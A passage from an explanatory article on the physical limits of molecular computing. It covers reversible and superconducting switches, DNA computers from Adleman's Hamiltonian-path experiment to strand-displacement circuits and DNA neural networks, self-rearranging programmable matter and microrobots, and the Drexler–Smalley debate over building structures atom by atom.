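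Reversible electronics is a stronger competitor to rod logic. *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules* (Merkle, 1989) discusses a superconducting switch, proposed by Konstantin Likharev, that would lose only 10⁻²⁴ joules per operation at 4 kelvin, with each operation taking a nanosecond. Cooling would raise the total to about 7.5 × 10⁻²³ joules even with a perfect refrigerator, but that is still less than a tenth of what Merkle then estimated for rod logic. But superconducting circuits are much bulkier than ordinary chips, so they would do less computing per kilogram.

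| Device | Energy lost per operation (joules) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lock, joint friction only | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | Estimated from a simulated joint |
| Lock, with imperfect energy recovery | 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²² | Rough estimate at 100 MHz |
| Rod-logic gate | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | Drexler's design |
| Likharev's switch, with ideal cooling | 7.5 × 10⁻²³ | Proposal as of 1989 |
| *Landauer limit at room temperature* | *2.9 × 10⁻²¹* | *Applies to each erased bit* |
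| Conventional transistor, lower bound | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Theoretical estimate |
| RTX 5080, per elementary operation | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | On sale, includes moving data |

Mechanical designs are also easier to analyse, because predicting whether one solid part will block another is simpler than predicting how electrons will behave in a nanometre-sized circuit. Rod logic is therefore a useful test case for molecular computing, even if nobody would choose to build it. A factory that could place every atom in a lock could probably also make molecular wires and switches, and its owners might well prefer those for speed. Both kinds of molecular computer depend on manufacturing methods that do not yet exist, whereas reversible electronics has reached the stage of test chips.

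## How far can molecules in solution compute?

Computers made of DNA strands floating in salt water, with no rigid parts, already work in the laboratory. They have found a route between cities, calculated square roots and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Most of these calculations take hours, and the largest circuits use only about a thousand kinds of strand.

### Adleman's seven cities

A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of base, known as A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C pairs with G, so two strands with matching sequences stick together and mostly don't stick to anything else in the tube. Chemists can make short strands with any sequence they choose.

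Adleman (1994) used this pairing in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems* to solve a puzzle about seven cities joined by one-way roads. The task is to find a route that starts at city 0, ends at city 6 and visits every other city exactly once. This is a Hamiltonian path problem, and every known method for solving it can take exponentially longer as the number of cities grows.

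Adleman gave each city a random sequence of 20 bases. The strand for a road consisted of the last ten bases of the city it left and the first ten of the city it entered. (For roads out of city 0 or into city 6, he used all 20 bases of that city.) He also made a "splint" for each city in between, a strand that pairs with the city's whole sequence. A splint for city 3 holds a road into city 3 end to end with a road out of it, and an enzyme then joins the two roads permanently. The experiment had five steps:

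1. Adleman mixed the roads, splints and enzyme in a tenth of a millilitre of liquid for four hours. The roads joined at random into strands that represented routes.
2. He used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA between two chosen sequences, to multiply only the routes from city 0 to city 6.
3. He sorted the strands by length in a gel and kept those 140 bases long, which represent routes with seven stops.
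4. He added magnetic beads carrying the splint for city 1, kept the strands that stuck to them, and washed away the rest. He then did the same for cities 2, 3, 4 and 5.
5. He checked whether any DNA remained.

A strand that passes every test has seven stops and includes all seven cities, so it visits each once. Some DNA remained, and it encoded the correct route.

Adleman's experiment took about seven days, including a full day to separate molecules with beads. The five middle cities can be ordered in only 120 ways, and a laptop could check them all in well under a second. He used about 3 × 10¹³ copies of the DNA for each road, although a single molecule encoding the right route would have been enough in theory.

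He expected larger problems to require more care with errors. The enzyme sometimes joins strands that represent roads that do not meet, a correct strand can fail to stick to its bead, and a wrong one can stick.

### More cities than the Earth has DNA for

The method looked promising because the number of laboratory procedures grows only in proportion to the number of cities, but the amount of DNA grows exponentially, as Adleman acknowledged. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated in *On the Weight of Computations* (1995) that using the method on 200 cities would take DNA weighing more than the Earth.

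If two roads leave every city and the tube has to contain just one copy of every possible route, each extra city doubles the number of routes and slightly lengthens the DNA strand that encodes each one. With 20 bases per city, the DNA for 200 cities would, by a rough estimate, weigh 300 trillion times as much as the Earth.

| DNA available | Most cities the method could handle |
|---|---|
| One gram | 61 |
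| One kilogram | 71 |
| One tonne | 80 |
| The mass of the Earth | 152 |

DNA strands form and react at the same time, so testing a billion routes takes little longer than testing one. But each route needs its own strand, so the mass of the computer grows exponentially instead of the running time. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, DNA computing provides more raw computing power, but solves such problems only in the sense that brute force can solve any exponential problem.

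Better algorithms can reduce the number of DNA strands needed, but the number still grows with the size of the problem. Boneh and colleagues (1996) judged that Adleman's method uses too many strands to be practical for large problems. Their own approach to a related problem, finding inputs that make a logic circuit output 1, needs about 2ⁿ strands for n inputs.

Conventional programs often avoid most of the search by ruling out huge families of routes without building them, whereas Adleman's method has to make the bad routes before it can discard them. In 2006, researchers used such a program to solve a closely related problem, finding a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points.

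### How one strand pushes off another

Later DNA computers work more like electronic circuits. According to *Synthetic DNA applications in information technology* (2022), de Silva and colleagues demonstrated the first molecular logic gate in 1993, shortly before Adleman's experiment. They used a molecule that glowed depending on which ions had bound to it. Most DNA circuits now rely on strand displacement, in which one strand pushes another off its partner.

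In DNA strand displacement, a long strand starts out paired with a shorter one, which leaves a few bases of the long strand bare. An input strand that matches the long strand binds to this bare stretch, called the toehold, then competes with the shorter strand for the remaining bases, one at a time, until the shorter strand falls off. The released strand has its own sequence, so it can act as the input to another gate. A longer toehold makes the reaction much faster, which lets designers control the order of events.

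Qian and Winfree (2011), in *Scaling Up Digital Circuit Computation with DNA Strand Displacement Cascades*, built AND and OR gates from the same set of molecules. A high concentration of a strand represents 1 and a low concentration represents 0, which in their tests were 90 and 10 nanomoles per litre. Both inputs release the same intermediate strand, so its concentration is the sum of theirs, which is 20, 100 or 180 nanomoles per litre when neither, one or both inputs are 1.

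"Threshold" molecules with long toeholds then quickly absorb the intermediate strand until the threshold molecules run out. With 0.6 units of threshold, some of the strand remains if either input is 1, so the gate computes OR. With 1.2 units, some remains only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND.

The surviving strands then release the output. A "fuel" strand pushes each surviving strand off the gate afterwards, so it can release another output. Every gate therefore restores even a weak signal to full strength, much as a transistor circuit does.

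A NOT gate is harder to build, because a missing strand cannot set off a reaction. The designers therefore represent each bit with two strands, one for 0 and one for 1, as Merkle's team did with a pair of links.

Qian and Winfree's largest circuit had 130 DNA strands and calculated the square root of any whole number up to 15, rounded down. The largest earlier circuit started with 12 kinds of DNA molecule. Caltech, where they worked, reported that one calculation took about ten hours.

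### Programmable gate arrays

The square-root circuit could compute only square roots. In *DNA-based programmable gate arrays for general-purpose DNA computing*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2023) made a set of 24 standard gates that a user can connect into different circuits by adding different "wiring" strands. They estimate that one array could form over 100 billion circuits.

They tested 103 of these circuits, with up to 11 gates and more than 300 strands in a tube. All 792 calculations gave the right answer within two hours. About 2 per cent of the output signals were ambiguous, but each bit has two signals, and comparing them settled every case. That is impressive for chemistry, though 792 calculations are too few to show whether the circuits are as reliable as a large computer would need. A circuit that failed on average once in 260 calculations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance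 of getting all 792 right.

Signals fade in long chains of gates, so Lv and colleagues divided larger calculations among several tubes. They captured the output of one tube on DNA origami, a long strand that many short ones fold into a chosen shape, then moved it to the next tube and released it. Five arrays of gates linked this way formed a circuit for solving simple quadratic equations, with 30 gates in 11 layers and about 500 strands. It gave the correct larger root for both equations they tried, x² − 3x = 0 and x² + x − 2 = 0. A person had to transfer the data between arrays, and the connected arrays ran about three times slower than separate ones.

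### The wiring problem

A chip can use the same electrical signal on every wire because the wires are in different places. In a well-mixed tube, every strand can reach every gate, so each connection needs its own sequence. *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* (2024) calls wiring millions of biomolecules this way "presently a herculean task", whereas chipmakers routinely print millions of wires.

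A tube can also hold only so much DNA. One of Qian and Winfree's signal strands is 35 bases long. A million different strands of that length, each at 100 nanomoles per litre, would add up to more than a kilogram of DNA per litre, which leaves little room for water. Using less of each kind would help, but the strands would meet less often. Diluting two reacting strands a thousandfold makes their reaction take a thousand times longer.

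Separate compartments can get around both limits if signals can pass between them without a person carrying the tubes. Lv and colleagues suggest enclosing each array in a tiny membrane-bound bubble, attaching it to DNA origami, or moving droplets automatically through fine channels.

### DNA that learns

Neural networks suit DNA better in some ways, because they can tolerate imprecise signals. They also work by summing many weighted inputs, and concentrations add up naturally. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* (2024) traces the growth of DNA neural networks from four artificial neurons to networks that recognise nine 100-bit patterns, and then 32 categories of 144-bit patterns.

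These networks can be slow. *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling* (2023) reports one that took about 36 hours to recognise handwritten digits at 25°C. Three cycles of freezing and thawing cut this to less than 20 minutes. As water freezes, it pushes the dissolved DNA into the remaining liquid, where the strands meet more often.

In the earlier networks, an electronic computer did the learning and researchers then built the result in DNA. In Cherry and Qian's *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (2025), the learning took place in the test tube. They presented each digit as a ten-by-ten grid of pixels, with a different strand for each pixel. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* explains that each training example switches on a set of "molecular wires" linking a digit to its features. The concentrations of these wires store what the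 network has learned. When the network receives a new digit, it glows in a colour that indicates the answer, such as red for 0 and blue for 1. Cherry and Qian trained the same set of molecules to recognise different sets of patterns.

The project took seven years, and the network uses about 1,200 kinds of strand, according to *A Profile in Courage*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. In 2011, Winfree said that molecular systems built with DNA nanotechnology had been doubling in size roughly every three years. Growth from 130 strands in 2011 to 1,200 in 2025 was slower, at about one doubling every four and a half years. At that pace, a circuit with a million kinds of strand would be more than 40 years away, assuming the tube could hold them.

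### Recharging a circuit with heat

Most DNA circuits work only once. Their gates start with stored energy and release it as strands pair up, so another calculation needs fresh DNA.

Qian and Tianqi Song found a way to reset the gates with heat. Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* (2025) describes how one strand keeps two others from pairing. An input removes the block, and the two strands pair up. A pulse of heat separates the strands, and as they cool, they return to the blocked arrangement before they can form the more stable one. The method worked for a logic circuit and a neural network.

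Earth.com's *Tiny nanoscale machines are made from DNA and 'reboot' with heat* reports that the circuits coordinated more than 200 kinds of strand, recharged within minutes and ran at least 16 times in a row. Only the remains of earlier inputs build up as waste. But recharging the circuits requires heating the whole tube, including the water, which takes far more energy than the strands store.

### DNA against silicon

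Adleman thought DNA might have advantages in speed, energy and density. He thought a larger version of his first step could join 10²⁰ pairs of strands. If that still took four hours, it would make about 7 × 10¹⁵ joins a second, thousands of times faster than the supercomputers of 1994. Nvidia's 2026 rack performs about 500 times as many four-bit operations a second, and it can do different calculations one after another.

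Adleman calculated that one joule could join 2 × 10¹⁹ pairs of molecules, which is 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per pair. That is about 17 times the Landauer limit and a 40,000th of what the RTX 5080 uses for an elementary operation. But this figure covers only the joining reaction. In the second step, he heated a twentieth of a millilitre of solution from 30 to 94°C and cooled it again, 35 times. Warming the water alone took about 470 joules. That is about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for each of the roughly 10¹⁴ joined pairs, a hundred million times the energy of the joining reaction.

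In a strand-displacement circuit, all the copies of a gate work on the same calculation, so a larger tube gives a stronger signal but no extra answers. A tenth of a millilitre at 100 nanomoles per litre contains six trillion copies of each gate. Even if each copy loses 10kT, one result takes 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ joules, about 100 million times as much as an elementary operation on the graphics card.

Smaller droplets would do much better. A droplet one micrometre wide, about the size of a bacterium, would hold around 30 copies of each gate, and each result would take about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A kilogram of water would fill 2 × 10¹⁵ of these droplets. If each droplet ran an 11-gate circuit in two hours, and 30 copies gave a clear enough signal, the kilogram would perform about 3 × 10¹² gate operations a second, roughly 1/70,000 of the rate for a kilogram of the 2026 rack.

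| | DNA in solution | Electronics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one logic operation | Minutes | Less than a nanosecond |
| Energy for one operation, reaction only | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J (joining two strands) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ J |
| Energy for one gate result in a tenth of a millilitre | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ J | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ J |
| Operations per second per kilogram | 3 × 10¹² (droplets, estimated) | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Volume for each stored bit | 1 nm³ | About 10⁷ nm³ (memory card) |

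### Storage is a different matter

DNA has a clear advantage in storage density. Each base can store two bits, so a kilogram of single-stranded DNA could in principle hold about 3.6 × 10²⁴ bits, about a fourteenth of what a kilogram of carbon would hold at one bit per atom. Practical systems store less because they need spare copies, error correction and labels showing where each strand belongs in the file.

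That density is little help to a computer that needs the data quickly. Machines write DNA by adding one base at a time to growing strands, and they read it by sequencing. In 2019, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated an automatic system that took 21 hours to write the word "hello" in DNA and read it back. Writing many strands in parallel raises the total rate but does not make a single item quick to retrieve. DNA is therefore better suited to archives that people seldom consult.

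Stored DNA does no processing, so in Tegmark's scheme it is a memory rather than a computer. To compute, the strands have to move and meet, which takes a lot of water. At 100 nanomoles per litre, there are about 17 million cubic nanometres of liquid per copy of a strand, more than a memory card uses to store a bit.

### Computing where the molecules are

Qian and Winfree wrote in 2011 that DNA computing had already "evolved away from competing with silicon" and towards controlling molecular systems from within. A chip inside a cell would need sensors to turn molecules into electrical signals and some way to turn its output back into chemistry, whereas a DNA circuit can take one molecule as input and release another as output. The circuit also doesn't need to be fast if it is responding to a disease that develops over days.

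Medical tests are the most developed example. Lv and colleagues built a classifier that detects a type of kidney cancer by measuring three microRNAs, short molecules that help control genes. It correctly sorted all 23 test samples, 18 cancerous and five healthy, in two hours. These were synthetic mixtures based on patient records, so the result does not show how well the test would work on patients. In separate experiments, gate arrays ran in cell culture, and the part that detects microRNA worked in a solution containing serum.

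*DNA strand displacement based computational systems and their applications* (2023) describes a similar classifier that responds to RNA from five genes. *Breast Tumor Diagnosis Based on Molecular Learning Vector Quantization Neural Networks* (2024) uses a DNA network to diagnose breast tumours. In *DNA Circuits That Learn*, Huang and Noh (2025) argue that networks like Cherry and Qian's could lead to tests that clinicians retrain where they treat patients.

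Qian also imagines circuits inside everyday materials, such as an aircraft coating that senses stress and repairs cracks for years, or a drug that keeps learning to fight new diseases. A few thousand slow gates might be enough for such smart matter, but the circuits would have to survive outside a laboratory tube and recharge far more than 16 times. Qian expects the work to take decades.

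## Can matter that rearranges itself serve as a general-purpose computer?

Programmable matter can be a general-purpose computer without rearranging itself. In the version that Toffoli and Margolus proposed in 1991, the cells stay fixed and only the data moves. The later, shape-changing version consists of tiny robots. A litre of server hardware would do thousands of times more computing than a litre of the smallest of these robots built so far.

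### CAM-8

Toffoli and Margolus's machine, the CAM-8, divides space into a lattice of sites that each hold a few bits. As Margolus explains, it alternates between two steps:

1. It shifts the data. Each layer of bits (one bit from every site) slides across the whole lattice in a chosen direction.
2. It updates the sites. The bits that have landed together at a site go into a lookup table, which gives the bits that replace them. Every site uses the same table.

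A simple model of a gas needs four bits per site, one for each compass direction, with a 1 standing for a particle heading that way. The shift moves every particle to the next site. If a site holds exactly two particles and they meet head-on, the table sends them off at right angles. Otherwise, it leaves the particles alone. Sound waves spread through this simulated gas, although no part of the rule describes them.

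Collisions can also perform logic. In one of the group's early models, particles behave like billiard balls. Two balls on crossing paths deflect each other only if both arrive, so the collision acts as an AND gate, with a ball on the deflected path indicating that both inputs were 1.

CAM-8 could simulate a circuit more directly, with one gate at each site and stored bits to steer signals between gates. In an MIT thesis, Agin (1997) developed a way to time the updates so that a signal passes through many gates in one sweep of the lattice. With enough sites and time, the lattice can therefore imitate any digital computer.

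The prototype had eight modules, each updating one site per tick of a 25-megahertz clock, so together they updated 200 million sites a second. Each site could hold 16 bits, so the machine updated about 3 billion bits a second. It used about as much hardware as a cheap workstation of 1993, yet Margolus reports that it matched the best supercomputers on large problems of this kind.

CAM-8 simulated a computing material but was not one itself. A computing material would have a processor at every site, whereas each CAM-8 module processed up to millions of sites in turn. *Simulating Three-Dimensional Hydrodynamics on a Cellular-Automata Machine* compares this to video hardware scanning a screen. The chips allowed machines with thousands of modules, but the first prototypes had only eight.

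Margolus (1999), in *Crystalline Computation*, acknowledges that CAM-8 did not have the impact its designers hoped for. Lattice gases simulated turbulent flow poorly, and researchers moved to methods that suited conventional computers. Most already had access to supercomputers, which cost about a thousand times more for the same lattice calculations but came with familiar software. These reasons show that a design close to the physics can lose to one with better software, though none of them is a flaw in the principle.

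### Utility fog, smart dust and claytronics

In 1993 the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall proposed utility fog, a mass of microscopic robots that would link arms to form objects. Each robot, or foglet, would have twelve extendable arms and a body about ten micrometres wide, roughly the size of a human cell. The foglets could form a chair, then flow aside to let someone walk through, by gripping, letting go and changing the length of their arms. Each would contain a computer and exchange power and data with its neighbours. Hall expected molecular manufacturing to supply the parts, but nobody has built a foglet.

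Smart dust, which has no way to rearrange itself, had a more modest aim. In the late 1990s Kristofer Pister's group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to fit a sensor, a processor, a power supply and an optical link into a cubic millimetre. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 temperature sensor with its own processor that occupies only 0.04 cubic millimetres and runs on 16 nanowatts, though it has no battery and needs power from outside.

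Carnegie Mellon's claytronics project planned to build units, called catoms, that would compute, stick together and climb over one another, and would eventually be less than a millimetre across. The working catoms were cylinders about 4.5 centimetres wide that used electromagnets to roll around each other on a table. The researchers also made a hollow tube one millimetre across that electrostatic forces could roll along a surface. Their Blinky Blocks, four-centimetre cubes that compute and exchange messages, need a person to move them.

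Electrostatic movement requires high voltages, which are hard to produce on a tiny chip. Engineers have since fitted a processor, a radio, an energy harvester and a 103-volt driver for the electrodes into a stack measuring 3 × 1.4 × 1.1 millimetres. The stack is close to the size of a complete catom, but a catom would also have to grip and climb.

### The DARPA design of 2006

The US military research agency DARPA sponsored a study of whether engineers could build shape-changing matter. *Realizing Programmable Matter* (Goldstein and Lee, 2006) presents a design for a sphere one millimetre across that weighs less than a milligram. A manufacturer would print circuits on a thin layer of silicon, cut it into a flower shape, and release it so that internal stress would curl the petals into a ball.

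Each ball would have 256 kilobytes of memory and a processor like Intel's 8086 of 1978, running a million instructions a second. It would store 0.26 millijoules and use a trillionth of a joule per instruction, so a full charge would last a little over four minutes of continuous computing. Electrodes on the balls' surfaces would let neighbouring balls recharge one another and would also move the balls at about five diameters a second.

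These were design figures, and the one for memory looks optimistic. The memory would hold about 2.1 million bits, but the whole ball would have only a little over two million transistors in the study's design. That is barely one transistor per bit, and the fast memory normally used in processors needs six.

Goldstein and Lee estimated that each ball would cost 1.6 cents. A solid life-size copy of a person would take 65 million balls and cost about $1 million, but a hollow one would take 1.5 million and cost $24,000.

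They considered the software harder than the hardware. If each of a million balls has a 99.9999 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 37 per cent, so any program has to tolerate failures. A central computer also cannot plan millions of separate movements. They favoured random methods, such as letting empty spaces drift through the mass like gas molecules. The mass grows where its surface releases new spaces into the interior and shrinks where the surface absorbs them, so no ball needs a map of the whole object.

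The study predicted the first usable applications within five to ten years. Twenty years later, no group has demonstrated the complete ball. General computing was a distant goal even in the original plan. Goldstein and Lee expected early versions to sense shapes or act as "digital clay", and expected all those processors to be used for intelligent objects only in "the very long term".

### The smallest robots with computers

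Lassiter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan built the smallest robots that can sense, compute and move without outside control. They made the robots from standard silicon chips. Each measures 0.21 × 0.34 × 0.05 millimetres, about the size of a single-celled paramecium. Earlier robots with programmable computers were at least 10,000 times larger by volume.

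Light powers the robots and carries their programs as a series of flashes. They swim in a shallow dish by passing a current between electrodes on their bodies, which drags the surrounding liquid. They have no moving parts to wear out and can work for months. In one test, robots measured the temperature of the liquid and reported it through a coded pattern of movements. In another, a robot searched for warmer water by swimming in an arc whenever the temperature fell and turning on the spot whenever it rose.

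Each robot has a power budget of about 100 nanowatts, of which swimming uses around 60. University of Michigan Engineering's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025) reports that even with this small budget, solar cells take up most of the robot. The engineers had to use an older type of transistor that leaks little current but takes up more room.

As a result, a robot can store only 32 instructions of 11 bits, plus 16 bytes of data and four one-byte registers. The total is 512 bits, or 64 bytes, about 4,000 times less than in the DARPA design. GRASP Lab's *This tiny swimming robot can think for itself* (2024) gives 128 bits, which matches the data memory alone. To make such short programs useful, the designers added special instructions that measure the temperature or perform a whole movement. The processor can also add, compare numbers and jump to another part of its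 program, so it is a general-purpose computer with hardly any memory. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that more advanced chipmaking could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold if leakage stays low.

The University of Michigan says the robots cost a penny each. According to the paper's detailed costing, each robot in the research batch cost somewhat under a dollar, and one cent is a realistic price for mass production.

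These robots are still a long way from shape-changing matter. They swim at three to five micrometres a second, so each takes well over a minute to cover its own length. They cannot grip one another or exchange messages. In the experiments of Lassiter and colleagues, the robots mostly worked singly, and the paper's demonstration of separate instructions used two, although the university describes them travelling in coordinated groups. Marc Miskin, who leads the Pennsylvania group, said in ASME's *The Push for Truly Autonomous Microrobots* that there is a limit to how clever one robot can become, and his group's next goal is communication between neighbours. Lassiter says in the article on the GRASP Lab site that this will require a redesign.

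Larger robots already cooperate. In 2014 a Harvard group used 1,024 Kilobots, three-centimetre robots that move on vibrating legs, to form shapes on a table by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Drone displays have since used more than 10,000 machines at once, but people plan those flights in advance. In 2025, researchers in Santa Barbara and Dresden described 20 disc-shaped robots that use magnets and motorised gears to hold and roll around one another. Together, the discs can flow like a liquid or stiffen enough to bear a load. They are about the size of small hockey pucks, thousands of times wider than the foglet bodies Hall imagined.

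### A litre of robots against a litre of servers

About 280 million of the Pennsylvania–Michigan robots would fit in a litre if packed without gaps. Lassiter and colleagues do not give a clock speed, but another chip with a similar power budget offers a rough guide. *NanoWattch* (2022) reports 320 clock cycles a second at 62 nanowatts and a maximum of 850. If each robot ran 850 instructions a second, the litre would run about 2.4 × 10¹¹ instructions a second.

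Nvidia's 2026 rack performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ four-bit operations a second. If it occupies about 1,500 litres, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ per litre, 10,000 times the number of instructions a litre of the robots would execute. The robots work on eight bits at a time, so each instruction could fairly count as two four-bit operations, which reduces the ratio to 5,000.

| One litre of… | Units | Instructions or operations per second |
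|---|---|---|
| Kilobots | About 27 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Microrobots, at an assumed 850 a second | 280 million | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| DARPA's planned spheres | 1 million | 10¹² |
| AI rack, 2026 | – | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

This comparison is too favourable to the microrobots, because light would reach only the outer layer of a solid ten-centimetre cube, about 0.3 per cent of the robots. Lighting them all at the brightness the researchers normally used would mean spreading the litre over 20 square metres and shining about 12 kilowatts on it. At a penny each, the robots would cost $2.8 million.

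A low-power chip can also be inefficient. At its most efficient setting, NanoWattch uses 168 trillionths of a joule per clock cycle, about 800 times what the RTX 5080 graphics card uses for a four-bit operation. A cycle can do more work than a four-bit operation, but not 800 times more. Slow chips lose much of their energy to leaking current.

Better chipmaking would help both the robots and servers. But the robots need space for solar cells, motors and grips that a server can use for processors, so a rearrangeable material should still provide less computing per litre than a fixed one made with the same technology. The ability to move would have to bring some other advantage to make up for that.

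### Is there one best arrangement?

Matter that rearranges itself could take the best form for each task, an obvious advantage that Gildert considers in her argument against computronium. No single arrangement is best for every task. Updating every pixel of an image is quickest with thousands of small processors if each pixel's new value depends only on its old one, but other calculations need one fast processor because each step uses the result of the last.

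She argues that rearranging the matter between tasks doesn't solve the problem, because working out the new arrangement is itself a computation. The cleverer the rearranging program, the more time the machine spends running it instead of doing the task. Someone must also write that program, which requires knowing what kinds of tasks will come up.

Universality is only a partial answer because, as Gildert points out, a machine that can run any program may not run it quickly. A basic Turing machine, for example, reads and writes a single tape one symbol at a time. To check whether a million-letter text reads the same backwards, it has to go back and forth between the two ends, which takes about 500 billion moves. An ordinary computer can jump straight to any letter and needs only half a million comparisons.

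Reconfigurable chips are a better option because they change their circuits without moving any matter. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains a grid of logic elements, and stored bits determine what each element does and how it connects to the others. Loading new bits changes the circuit, usually in less than a second.

The engineers Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose measured the overhead of this flexibility in 2007. For circuits made only of basic logic, an FPGA took about 35 times the area of a custom chip, ran three to four times slower and used 14 times the power. So Gildert is right that general-purpose hardware carries an overhead. Goldstein and Lee accept this overhead for programmable matter, noting that FPGAs were slow, large and used a lot of power but were also the fastest-growing part of the silicon market in 2006.

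Whether rearranging is worthwhile depends on the length of the task. Suppose a special arrangement is *s* times faster than the general one, and changing to it takes a time *R*. The change saves time only if the task would take longer than

R × s/(s − 1)

on the general arrangement. With a fourfold speed-up, the task has to last at least a third longer than the change itself. For an FPGA, this is a second or so. DARPA's spheres would take 20 seconds to cross a ten-centimetre block at their planned speed, so the task would have to last about 27 seconds. For the microrobots, which would take about seven hours to swim that far, it would be more than nine hours.

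Moving would reduce the spheres' computing much more through lost time than through energy use. According to the design figures, a sphere would take 20 seconds to cross the block and use as much energy as it needs to run 7,000 instructions, but it could have run 20 million instructions in that time.

A few fixed designs might make rearrangement unnecessary. Suppose a block devotes a tenth of its material to each of ten kinds of circuit. A task that suits one kind and can use any amount of hardware would run a tenth as fast as in a block built only for that task. That loss is small compared with the gap of more than 10¹⁴, before allowing for heat, between the 2026 rack and a kilogram of million-atom logic elements. Heat limits strengthen the case for fixed designs, because if most of a dense block has to stay switched off anyway, it can hold many specialised circuits and power only the ones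 that suit the current task.

This reply assumes that ten or perhaps a hundred designs would cover most useful work. Gildert thinks the best arrangement varies vastly from task to task. Yet data centres already do most of their work on a few kinds of chip, though this is partly because programmers choose methods that suit the chips they have.

Gildert also observes that a helium atom "computes" its own energy levels with far less material than a computer needs to simulate it. She says a computation is most efficient when it is close to what the matter would do naturally. But helium gives only the answer for helium, so the example shows that a general-purpose computer needs extra material without establishing that it needs too much.

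Readers of the blog Futurismic accused Gildert of attacking a straw man. One argued that computronium means the densest computer anyone can build from matter, whether or not every atom takes part. Another said that current chips are far from the best possible arrangement. Under the first reader's weaker definition, her objection rules out a material that is perfect for all purposes but still allows a very good one.

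Margolus had already suggested in 1999 that the hardware should stay uniform and any irregularities should come from the program. Programmers would arrange a calculation in space much as engineers now arrange the parts of a chip. This design removes the need to rearrange matter, but they still have to know the task well enough to lay it out efficiently.

### Signal delay and steps that must wait

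Laying out a calculation is difficult because signals take time to travel. The kilogram of million-atom logic elements would form a cube about 6.6 centimetres wide at the density of diamond. At a trillion cycles a second, light travels 0.3 millimetres per cycle, so a signal would take at least 220 cycles to cross the cube. If the signal moved one element per cycle, as on a simple lattice, it would take nearly four million cycles.

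A signal on a three-dimensional lattice can reach at most about *t*³ elements in *t* steps, so the number of steps needed to combine results from *N* elements grows at least as fast as the cube root of *N*. If any two processors could exchange data instantly, adding a million numbers would take 20 rounds, because each round halves the count. But in a cube of a million processors, the farthest corners are 297 steps apart. If each step took a DARPA sphere ten instructions, a message between those corners would take three milliseconds.

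More hardware does not help with steps that must wait for each other. If a fraction *f* of a program has to run in sequence, *N* processors can speed it up by at most

1/(f + (1 − f)/N).

When *f* is one per cent, the speed-up never exceeds 100, however large *N* is. The litre of 280 million microrobots would run such a program at 85,000 instructions a second at most, slightly fewer than Intel's first microprocessor ran in 1971.

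Gildert's example of a sequential calculation is to find the hundredth value of

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + 3zₙ + 1.

Each value depends on the one before, and there is no obvious shortcut. If the sequence starts from zero, the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. The exact hundredth value has more than 10²⁹ digits, too many for a kilogram of carbon to store at one bit per atom.

Keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number stops the values from growing, but the steps still have to run in order. The MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest used a similar calculation for a puzzle in 1999. It requires nearly 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for three and a half years. Another team finished weeks later, after about two months of computing, with an FPGA set up for fast squaring.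 Rearranging the circuit made each squaring much faster, but the team still couldn't run the squarings in parallel.

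## Can solid structures be built atom by atom?

Researchers have built solid structures atom by atom, but only very small ones. In 2026 an Ottawa company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported placing 18 carbon atoms in a chosen pattern on silicon by pressing molecules against the surface. By comparison, Merkle's molecular lock, which is only part of a logic gate, would contain 120,695 atoms. The experiments matter mainly because chemists and physicists had argued for decades about whether building this way was possible.

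### Drexler's positioned chemistry

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. The molecules meet at every angle, so the chemist has to choose ingredients that react only in the right place. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed instead that a mechanical arm would hold a reactive fragment and press it against one spot on the object under construction. Other spots may be just as reactive, but the fragment would never touch them. The push would also help start the reaction, which in ordinary chemistry often takes heat.

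He called a general-purpose machine of this kind an assembler. It would work in a vacuum, because its most useful fragments would react with air or water, and it would build mostly in stiff materials such as diamond.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were impossible. He gave two reasons in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*.

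Smalley called the first problem "fat fingers". Adding one atom to a structure also disturbs its neighbours, so a reaction involves perhaps five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. He argued that a machine would need a finger to control each of them. Since the fingers are made of atoms too, they would not all fit. He called the second problem "sticky fingers", because an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not detach at its destination.

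*Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between the two men in 2003. Drexler replied that his machines neither had nor needed such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions in cells. Ribosomes build proteins by holding the end of a growing chain beside the next amino acid, and the bond forms without anything gripping the individual atoms.

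Smalley accepted the example but argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only the kinds of material that living things make. It could not make a silicon crystal or steel. He asked what would do the enzymes' job if Drexler's assemblers did not use them.

Drexler answered that conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, instead of random motion in a liquid. Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that Drexler was living in a "pretend world". Two molecules pushed together can react in several ways, and Smalley thought simple mechanical motion could not determine which reaction took place.

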